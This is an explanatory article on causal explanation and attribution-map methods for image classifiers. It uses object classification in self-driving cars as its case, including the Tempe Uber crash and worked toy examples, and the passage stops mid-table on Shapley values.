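# Causal explanation and pixel attribution for image classifiers, with object classification in self-driving cars as the case

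## How a driving system classifies an object, and three kinds of "why" question

An object classifier is a neural network that takes an image, or a region of one, scores it for each of several classes, and outputs the class with the highest score. In a self-driving car, the classes include pedestrian, bicycle, vehicle and traffic sign. Training sets the network's millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network labelled one patch of street "pedestrian" but did not give another patch that label. The usual aid is an attribution map (also called a saliency map or heat map), a picture that assigns each pixel or region a number for its importance to the output. Critics say that these maps give only correlational insight, and that engineers and accident investigators need a causal explanation of what produced the label and what would have changed it.

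How much hangs on that difference depends partly on what the label goes on to do inside the car.

### From the camera image to the brakes

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides a self-driving car's work into perception, localization, planning and control. Perception, which includes classification, finds the road surface and the objects on it. Localization works out where the car is, planning chooses a route and a way through the traffic, and control turns the plan into steering and braking.

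A camera frame arrives as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An object detector, a network that locates and classifies objects in an image, passes this grid through many layers. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger patterns such as a leg or a wheel. For each bounding box that might contain an object, the detector outputs the box's position and size and one raw score per class. Most detectors then convert the raw scores into shares between 0 and 1, commonly with the softmax formula, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Raw scores of 4 for pedestrian, 2 for bicycle and 1 for vehicle become shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the bicycle score rises to 4 and the other scores stay the same, the pedestrian share drops to 49%. Anyone explaining "the pedestrian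 output" therefore has to specify whether they mean the raw score or the share.

A single frame doesn't show motion, so a tracker matches each box to a box in earlier frames. This gives every object a history of positions, from which the system can work out a heading and a speed. A prediction module uses the history and the label to predict the paths the object might take, and the planner searches for a path for the car that stays clear of them. The label matters here because a bicycle and a parked van in the same spot call for different guesses about where they will be in three seconds.

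Not all systems keep these stages separate. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, contrast the modular pipeline with end-to-end driving, in which one learned model maps sensor data directly to control commands. In a modular system, engineers can trace a fault to the module where it began, but errors in early modules pass to later ones and accumulate. An end-to-end system has no hand-offs between modules, so engineers can't trace its faults this way. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, write that it is often unclear whether an explanation of an end-to-end network concerns its perception, how it combined the perceived information, or its driving decision.

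Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a design somewhere in between. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data over time, and a system that keeps explicit objects and their attributes, partly so that it can check its driving while the car is on the road. The diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the encoder passing on both objects and embeddings, which are long lists of unnamed numbers that the network computes. So there is still a label to explain, but a mistake in it may do less damage than it once did, because the embeddings can carry information that the label loses.

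### The Tempe crash

The label mattered a great deal in the crash that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The woman, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

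The sequence makes sense only if you know the software's rules. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, by the board's investigator Ensar Becic, describes them. The software assigned each object a goal based on its label. An object in a traffic lane labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" generally got the goal of travelling along that lane with the traffic. An object labelled "other", meaning unknown, got no goal, so the software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and started again.

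| Seconds before impact | Label and sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle (lidar) | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle, unchanged | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle (lidar) | standing still |
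| 2.5 | bicycle, unchanged | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other (lidar) | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle (lidar) | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking across the road from left to right the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would. For most of that time, it treated her as a stationary object off to the side whenever her label changed. If the label lasted a moment longer, it predicted that she was a vehicle or cyclist travelling up the left lane. Both predictions put her outside the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. Uber had designed the system to hold back braking for one second in an emergency because it feared false alarms. After that second, the software planned only a gradual slowdown and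 sounded an alert, because braking within its permitted limits could not have prevented the collision. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and a single correct label among the changing ones would have made little difference. According to Becic's account for the NTSB, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still project a path from a pedestrian's observed speed and direction, but only if it kept detecting the object as a pedestrian, so a steady label might have made a large difference.

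The NTSB went further, writing that the system never classified her as a pedestrian, or predicted her path correctly, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The claim about her path follows from the system's rules, but the claim about the label is harder to assess. The NTSB wrote elsewhere that the software could identify pedestrians, and it attributed the failure in this case to the difficulty of identifying objects at all. Settling the question would require rerunning the night's sensor data with a crosswalk added to the car's map to see whether the label changed.

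Uber simulated the crash with a later version of its software, from September 2018. It told the board that with this version the car would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and not hit her. The new version kept the tracking history when a label changed, allowed for people crossing mid-block and no longer held back the brakes, but it contained other changes too, so the result does not isolate the effect of the labels. Volvo simulated its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. Assuming ideal sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The board also calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named the operator's distraction by her phone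 as the probable cause. Evidently, several statements of the form "the crash would not have happened if" can be true of the same crash, and choosing among them requires a definition of an actual cause, for which formal versions exist.

A map of important pixels would have been of limited use here, because every label in the table came from radar or lidar. In the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

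### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Someone who asks why the software called the woman a bicycle could be asking any of three questions. Karimi (2026), who argues in *Position* that explainable AI is causal inquiry, gives the standard definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

A "why" question may be about *association*, meaning which features and labels occur together. For example, in Uber's logs, do objects away from crosswalks get the label "bicycle" more often than objects on them? We can answer that by counting. The notation for association is P(Y = y | X = x), the probability of the label y among the cases where the feature X happens to have the value x.

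The questioner may instead want to know what happens if we change something. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what its usual causes would have made it. We write the probability that Y = y when X is set to x as P(Y = y | do(X = x)), where "do" distinguishes setting X to x from observing that X = x. An example is adding a crosswalk to the map and rerunning the classifier on a thousand logged scenes.

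The family of the woman in Tempe, or a court, would more likely ask whether the car would have braked in time that night if the software had kept her tracking history. The answer would be a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened in this particular case had something been different. Unlike an average over a thousand scenes, a counterfactual keeps everything else about the case the same, including her walking speed and the car's position. Zablocki and colleagues make a related distinction between the "where" question answered by a map (which regions had the most influence) and the "what" question answered by a counterfactual explanation (which smallest change to the input would have switched the output).

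These questions can have different answers in practice, and the best recent evidence of this from driving concerns planned movement, not labels. *Attention* is a set of weights that many networks use to combine their inputs, and researchers often read a high weight on an object as a sign that the object matters to the car's driving. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) compares such readings with a causal reference obtained by counterfactual analysis, using more than 80,000 synthetic scenes and PlanT 2.0, a planner that works on objects, not pixels. Attention weights correlated with relevance, but they did not consistently pick out all the relevant objects, and they tended to flag objects with little or no impact on the driving.

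### Structural causal models, and two systems to model

Counts alone can't answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals, which also require an account of which variables determine which others. A structural causal model provides that account. It takes some variables as given, as background conditions, and has an equation for each remaining variable that specifies how other variables determine it. A probability distribution over the background conditions represents everything that varies from case to case for reasons outside the model.

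How busy a street is affects both whether the road authority paints a crossing there and how many people are on foot. In a model with those three variables, seeing stripes is evidence that the street is busy, and so that people are about. To compute the effect of painting stripes, one deletes the equation for stripes, sets their value to "present", and recalculates whatever depends on them. The street's busyness stays the same, because painting stripes does not affect it in this model. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, which Karimi lists as abduction, action and prediction. One infers the background conditions of the actual case from what happened, changes the one variable, and recomputes with those conditions held fixed.

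An object classifier involves two systems that could be modelled this way, and many confusions about "causal" explanation come from switching between them. One is the world that produced the image, including the road authority, the weather, the people and the camera. The other is the network that turns the image into a label. Karimi uses one symbol for the predictive model and another for the causal model of the world. In the network, the variables are the pixels, the layers and the output, and the equations are the network's arithmetic. Its engineers have every equation, and they can set any variable and run the network again. If the network has no random parts, the background conditions are the properties of the input image, so the engineers can compute a counterfactual by running the network once more.

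Nobody knows the causal equations that govern a street scene, and they are hard to work out from data. Karimi explains that unobserved common causes can make two things look connected when neither acts on the other, and that several causal models may fit the same observations equally well. He nonetheless offers a proof that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for complete answers to the questions that explanation methods try to answer. The necessity half is less surprising than it sounds, because Karimi defines a complete answer as one that agrees with the true model and assumes that the questions, taken together, can tell any two models apart. He denies that this is a tautology and presents it as an ideal to measure methods against, as statisticians measure classifiers against the best one possible, which seems a reasonable use for it. He also concedes that correlational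 explanations, including attribution maps, may suffice where the aim is only to spot patterns, biases or anomalies.

### The three-patch example

The distinctions are easier to keep hold of with numbers. The following classifier is invented, and no car uses it. It looks at three patches of an image: a person P, wheels W and crossing stripes S. Each is 1 if visible and 0 if masked, and a patch that was never in the scene also counts as 0. The score is

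score = 3P + 2S − 2W

and the label is "pedestrian" if the score is at least 2. There are only eight possible inputs.

| Person P | Wheels W | Stripes S | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not pedestrian |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | pedestrian |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | not pedestrian |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | not pedestrian |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | pedestrian |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | pedestrian |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | not pedestrian |
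| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | pedestrian |

In the second row, the crossing is empty, but the classifier labels it "pedestrian". Suppose it learned to rely on stripes because the training images often showed people standing on crossings. The link between stripes and pedestrians is then a spurious correlation, a regularity in the training data that predicts the label but isn't part of what makes the label correct. Zablocki and colleagues cite the risk that a driving model will base its decisions on such correlations as one of the main reasons for wanting explanations.

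Suppose that in a collection of scenes without wheels, a person is present in 80% of the scenes with stripes and 20% of those without. The mean score is 3 × 0.8 + 2 = 4.4 with stripes and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 without, a difference of 3.8. Adding stripes to any one of the images, with everything else unchanged, raises the score by exactly 2. The other 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 arises because people are present more often in scenes with stripes. Someone who only compared the two kinds of scene might mistake the full 3.8 for the influence of stripes on the score.

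The gap also appears in the labels. If half the scenes have stripes, the classifier labels all of the striped scenes "pedestrian" and 20% of the others, a difference of 80 percentage points. With stripes added to every image, it labels 100% of them "pedestrian", compared with 50% when the stripes are masked in every image, which is the share of scenes with a person. The effect of the intervention is therefore 50 points.

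The interventions so far changed the picture. Painting stripes on the road intervenes in the other causal system, and even with the same classifier, the effect depends on why stripes and people occur together, which isn't in the formula. If people come to cross because the stripes are there, and that alone explains the difference between 80% and 20%, then painting stripes raises the mean score by the full 3.8. If busy places attract both stripes and people, painting stripes on a quiet road won't bring anyone, and the score rises by 2.

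The effect of a change in a single case can differ from its average effect. With a person on a striped crossing and no wheels in view, the score is 5. Masking the stripes would have lowered it to 3 and left the label the same. On the empty crossing, the same change lowers the score from 2 to 0, and the scene is no longer labelled "pedestrian". A person pushing a bicycle across an unmarked road scores 1, which is too low for that label. Either masking the wheels or adding stripes would have raised the score to 3 and made the label "pedestrian". Both statements are exactly true of this classifier, but we can't infer from them what would have happened if the road had really had a crossing there, since the person might then have crossed at another time or place.

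## How attribution maps are computed

The three-patch classifier has only eight possible inputs, so we can run it on all of them. A small image of 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixels, and the number of ways to mask them has more than 15,000 digits. Attribution maps of real networks therefore rely on shortcuts. Gradient methods compute how steeply the output rises or falls as the pixels change. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image, run the network again and compare the outputs. Attention maps display weights that the network already computes when it classifies an image.

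The best-known of these methods appeared between 2013 and 2018 and are still in use. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) covers two of the oldest, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. What each method does to the image matters, because a method that never changes the image can't test the effect of a change.

### Gradients

The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a simple case. If the score were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel counts. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image I₀ it behaves almost like one:

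S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

To get w, the software runs the image through the network once and then applies backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to calculate how each internal number affects the error. Here it runs from the class score back to the pixels. Each pixel gets three slopes, one per colour, and the map shows the largest, ignoring signs. Computing this full-resolution map takes one forward and one backward pass and doesn't change the image. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score rather than the softmax share, which also depends on the other classes.

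The textbook describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at". The calculation supports something narrower, namely that a tiny change there would move the score. A pixel can matter a great deal without passing that test, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a network that has a single input x:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

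ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then saturates, staying at 1 for any larger x. If the actual input is x = 2, the gradient is 0, so the map would show x as irrelevant, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. A classifier with ample evidence of a pedestrian may also be saturated, so that no small change to the image affects its output.

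Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a path. It starts from a masking value b for every pixel, usually black, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over the images b + α(x − b), with α running from 0 to 1

In the saturated example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference.

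With a black baseline, the images along the path are dimmed copies of the original. Integrated gradients therefore runs the network on changed images, but it dims the whole image at once and never hides one region while leaving the rest visible. Where a pixel is already black, xᵢ − bᵢ is 0, so its attribution is also 0. This is a problem for driving at night, because a pedestrian's black coat has zero attribution even if the network relied heavily on the dark silhouette.

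The carmaker XPeng uses the method on a driving model that runs in its vehicles. In *TuringPAI* (2026), its engineers computed integrated-gradients maps for images from seven cameras to compare two versions of the model, one of which passes a compressed visual summary to its later stages. The maps explain the model's planned path for the next six seconds, not object labels.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Many image networks are convolutional, which means that each layer slides small pattern detectors across the image and produces one grid of numbers per detector, called a feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last such layer, where the patterns are most like parts of objects and the grid still records where they are. For each feature map Aₖ, one averages the gradient of the class's raw score y over all the cells, which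 gives a weight αₖ. The attribution map is then a weighted sum:

αₖ = average over cells (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The ReLU removes everything that counts against the class. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it doesn't change the image. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the networks tested. On a 224-pixel image, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so a distant pedestrian may fit inside one or two cells. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and smooths it, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

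Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied all three gradient methods to networks that decide whether accelerating, steering left and steering right are available. They compared the maps with a simpler procedure that masks one object's whole bounding box at a time. The object maps were better at identifying what the decision depended on and at persuading people, though only five people took part in the second comparison. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) used saliency maps to check whether a steering network adapted to Australian highways had come to depend on different parts of the road. Both studies concern driving actions, not object labels.

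### Masking at random

Perturbation methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, so an outside investigator can use them on a system whose internals are secret. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and RISE, differ in just three choices: how they remove part of the input, which output they measure, and how they summarize the results as one number per part.

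LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, such as a sleeve or a piece of kerb. It then greys out random sets of superpixels and records the network's output for each altered image. Finally, it fits a linear model g to the results, with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each grey one. The fit minimises

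Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the network's output for the altered image z, and the weight π(z) shrinks as z becomes less like the original. The coefficients of g are the attributions. To keep the explanation readable, LIME retains only a limited number of superpixels, ten in the authors' image examples. By default it uses 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). In 2016, explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

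Using superpixels limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues note that showing and hiding patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The same would apply to a pedestrian classifier that depends on how dark the whole scene is. Driving researchers have still built on the approach. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) divides images from several cameras into superpixels, searches for important coarse regions, and then refines the search inside them. It too explains planned paths, aiming to detect planning errors from the pattern of the attributions.

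RISE does without superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's importance as the average score over random masks in which that pixel is visible. The procedure sets each cell of a 7 × 7 grid to visible or hidden with equal probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. It multiplies the image by this mask, which dims the hidden areas to black, and runs the network. After N masks M₁ to M_N, the map is

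importance of a pixel ≈ (1 / (N × m)) × Σᵢ f(image × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(pixel)

where m is the average mask value, here 1/2. The authors avoided masking single pixels independently because scattered small changes can swing a network's output for no meaningful reason, and because there would be far too many masks to sample.

Each map took 4,000 runs for one network and 8,000 for another. In one example, a network identified a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. About half of each altered image is dark, so it differs from the original much more than a dimmed copy does.

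### Shapley values

When several patches produce an output together, it isn't obvious how to divide the credit. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, answers this by uncovering the patches one at a time and crediting each with the change it brings. The change depends on what is already visible, so one averages over every possible order. For M patches, this gives

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

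where S runs over all the sets of patches that don't include i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those patches come before i.

In the three-patch example with everything visible, a person stands with a bicycle on a crossing. The score is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 and the label is "pedestrian". If f is the score, the order in which the patches are uncovered makes no difference, because uncovering the person always adds 3, uncovering the stripes always adds 2 and uncovering the wheels always subtracts 2. The Shapley values are therefore 3 for the person (P), 2 for the stripes (S) and −2 for the wheels (W).

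If f is the label, with 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for anything else, the order matters a lot:

| Order of uncovering | Label after each step | Person P | Stripes S | Wheels W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, W | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P, W, S | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| S, P, W | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S, W, P | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| W, P, S | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W, S, P | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
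| Average | | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

In the first row, the person alone is enough for the label, so the stripes, added later, receive no credit. In the second, adding the wheels removes the label, and adding the stripes restores it.

A reader of the score map would conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the person, and that the wheels count against "pedestrian" as strongly as the stripes count for it. A reader of the label map would conclude that the stripes matter exactly as much as the person, and the wheels half as much. An engineer checking for a spurious correlation might accept the first map but be concerned by the second. Both maps are correct for the same classifier and image, but they explain different outputs, and a published heat map often doesn't make clear which output it is for.

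Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. An exact calculation needs the output for every set of patches, which for 50 superpixels is about a million billion runs. Their Kernel SHAP method instead samples masks and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with a different weight for a mask that leaves k of the M patches visible:

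(M − 1) / [(number of ways to choose k patches from M) × k × (M − k)]

They proved that with these weights, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if the fit covers every mask. The untouched image and the fully masked one have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly on both.

Kernel SHAP fills the hidden patches of an image with values from other images in a reference set. Ideally, according to Lundberg and Lee, it would use the network's average output given the visible patches, with the hidden ones varying as they do in reality. That average is hard to compute, so the method chooses the replacement values as if the hidden and visible parts were unrelated. In street scenes, this produces collages in which a piece of one street may sit in the middle of another.

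Lundberg and Lee support their choice with a theorem that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties they consider desirable. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar case for integrated gradients, based on different properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and they prove four replacement uniqueness results.

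Such theorems can't show which map is right, since the two methods can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with baseline 0 and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley method splits it equally between the two. They concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

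### One image, six maps

The three-patch image shows how much the choice of method and output matters even when there is nothing left to estimate. These are the attributions with all three patches visible and 0 as the masking value, in the order person, stripes, wheels:

| Method | Map of the score | Map of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, signs ignored | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 2, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |
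| Grad-CAM | 3, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| LIME | 3, 2, −2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 |
| Shapley values | 3, 2, −2 | 2/3, 2/3, −1/3 |
| RISE | 3, 2.5, 0.5 | 3/4, 3/4, 1/4 |

In the Grad-CAM row, the last layer is assumed to have one feature map per patch. In the LIME row, all eight masks have equal weight and all three patches are kept.

In the score column, the plain gradient map shows the wheels as prominently as the stripes, and the Grad-CAM map omits them, although they count against "pedestrian". RISE gives them a positive value, 0.5, because it reports the average score when the wheels are visible, not the difference they make. A reader can tell that the wheels lower the score only by comparing this value with the average over all eight masks, which is 1.5. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that heat maps from LIME and RISE are not directly comparable,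 because the methods have no common definition of an explanation.

The label column is all zeros for the gradient methods because the label jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and is flat everywhere else. Engineers avoid this by using the score or the softmax share instead. LIME produces nonzero values for the label, but its linear model predicts 3/4 for the full image, when the true value is 1. Kernel SHAP's infinite weights remove that error, and in this example they are the only reason its answer for the wheels is −1/3 rather than −1/2.

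### From classifiers to detectors

A classifier gives one score per class, so there is a definite number to explain. An object detector proposes many boxes, and when a mask darkens part of the image, the boxes move, merge or vanish. To measure how the mask affected the detection of a particular pedestrian, one must first decide which new box, if any, corresponds to that pedestrian.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this with D-RISE, which uses the same kind of random masks as RISE but replaces the class score with a measure of how well the detection survives. The measure compares the original detection with each box that the detector proposes for the masked image:

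similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. Objectness is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object, and D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that don't output it.

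Suppose that under one mask the detector proposes a box with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5. Its overall similarity is the product of the three, 0.36. If another box has values of 0.3, 1 and 0.9, its overall similarity is 0.27. D-RISE uses the higher figure, 0.36, as the mask's weight, and the map is the weighted sum of all the masks. A mask therefore gets a low weight if the box moves away, its class changes or its objectness falls. The map doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a bright region may have helped the detector place the box but not label it.

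Most of the experiments used 5,000 masks, which took about 70 seconds per image with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. That is far too slow for a moving car but would be acceptable in an investigation afterwards. An investigator can also draw a target box around a pedestrian that the detector missed and check which regions would have supported that detection. The maps also showed detectors using evidence from outside the box, such as ski poles when detecting skis. Some gradient-based methods are faster, including ODAM, which *PIEDet* (2026) describes as extending gradient-weighted maps to individual detections.

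In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) used D-RISE to compute attribution maps for the detector YOLOv8s on 300 pedestrians from each of two datasets filmed from moving vehicles, PIE and JAAD. Pedestrians take up so little of a driving image that most random masks would hide only scenery, so he cropped each image to about three times the width and height of the pedestrian's box. He used 2,000 masks per map and repeated each map with five sets of masks, for a total of six million detector runs.

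He compared D-RISE with EigenCAM, which displays the main pattern in one layer's activations after a single forward pass, without changing the image or referring to any class. The D-RISE maps more faithfully identified the pixels that the detector depended on. Their faithfulness differed between the two datasets, even among detections of similar, moderate strength, so a good result on one set of streets may not hold on another.

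### Attention weights

Many recent vision networks are transformers, which divide the image into patches and repeatedly pass information to each patch from the others. The network computes a query and a key for every patch, both lists of numbers. It multiplies one patch's query with the keys of all the patches and uses the softmax formula to turn the results into shares, called attention weights. The patch then receives an average of information from all the patches, weighted by these shares.

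Attention weights are convenient to display as maps because the network has already computed them, there is one for each patch, and the patches form a grid that fits over the photograph. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) maps them in BADAS-2.0, a collision-warning system from the dashcam company Nexar. The method takes the weights from later layers (12 to 20 in the largest version) and gives more influence to recent frames, with each time step counting about 61% as much as the next. It then averages the layers into a 16 × 16 grid and enlarges it to 256 × 256 pixels. This needs only one forward pass, but the network has to run a slower version of the attention calculation that exposes the weights.

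The resulting map explains a collision warning rather than an object label. Goldshmidt and colleagues checked the maps by testing whether the brightest pixel fell inside a box that people had drawn around the danger. It did in 52% of 1,894 clips for the largest model and 72% for a model less than a third of its size, compared with 11.5% for a random pixel. Yet the two models predicted collisions about equally well. The test measures how closely the maps agree with human annotators, which is useful for a driver's display, but it can't establish that the bright region caused the warning.

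Attention maps have other limits. The weights are never negative, so the map can't show that a region counts against an output. A classifier with several classes would compute the weights before scoring any class, so the map would be the same for "pedestrian" and "bicycle". Attention is also only one of the routes by which information travels through a network, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Computing the map doesn't alter the image or the weights, so it doesn't test whether the output would have been different without the highlighted region.

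## In what sense attribution maps are correlational

Rawal, Raglin and colleagues write in *A Comparison of Causal Discovery and Explainable AI (XAI) for Image Datasets* that explanation methods can account for a system's decisions, but "these decisions are based on correlation and not causation". They trained a network to tell tigers from zebras, using 500 images of each. They also ran a causal discovery algorithm, which infers causes from data, on a table of 17 attributes of the animals. The algorithm's graph linked 11 attributes directly to the class, including diet, strength and habitat. LIME's attribution maps highlighted the head, pattern, colour and fur.

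Rawal and colleagues criticize LIME for being unable to highlight diet or strength, which the photographs don't show. The network received only pixels, so a map that attributed the classification to the zebra's diet would have been wrong about the network, however relevant diet is to being a zebra. The word "correlational" may describe what a network learned or how someone computed the map, and a network can learn correlations even if the map was not computed from correlations.

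### A correct map of a badly trained network

The standard driving example is a scenario in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which concerns braking rather than object labels. Two identical networks learn to drive by imitating recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict "brake" from the light alone and do well on the recordings. This fails on the road, because the light stays off until the car brakes and the network doesn't brake until the light is on.

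*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light. The network relied on the light, which was the wrong visible sign of the hazard to use.

De Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in video games and simple control tasks by adding the player's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with this addition predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't trained on, but it scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment in a simulated city, again about planned movement. A driving network that received the car's recent path matched the recordings better than one without it, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the collision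 counts varied widely.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions one work that rejected the causal diagnosis and attributed the problem to covariate shift, meaning that the network's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. The paper calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" under either name.

Suppose an engineer makes an attribution map for the first network, and it correctly highlights the brake light. The human driver's braking turns on the light, and De Haan and colleagues point out that setting the light on or off would not affect that braking. It would affect the network's braking, so a complete causal account of this network would also include the light, just as a causal account of the three-patch classifier has to include the stripes. Exposing the correlation the network learned is a good reason to make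 the map, but the engineer still has to know from another source that the light is a consequence of braking.

### Credit for pixels the network ignores

Some maps do reflect correlations between patches of the image. Lundberg and Lee's ideal is to average over whatever usually accompanies the visible patches. Kernel SHAP approximates this by filling the hidden patches as if they were unrelated to the visible ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation is correct and the ideal is wrong.

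Their example needs only two inputs. In a street-scene version, a classifier outputs 1 if the image shows a person and 0 otherwise, and ignores stripes. Half the images in the data show a person on stripes, and the other half show neither. The image to explain shows both. The table gives the classifier's average output when only some of the patches are known.

| Known patches | Hidden patch matches the visible one (conditional) | Hidden patch drawn independently (interventional) |
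|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| stripes only | 1 | 1/2 |
| person only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the stripes** | **1/4** | **0** |
| **Shapley value of the person** | **1/4** | **1/2** |

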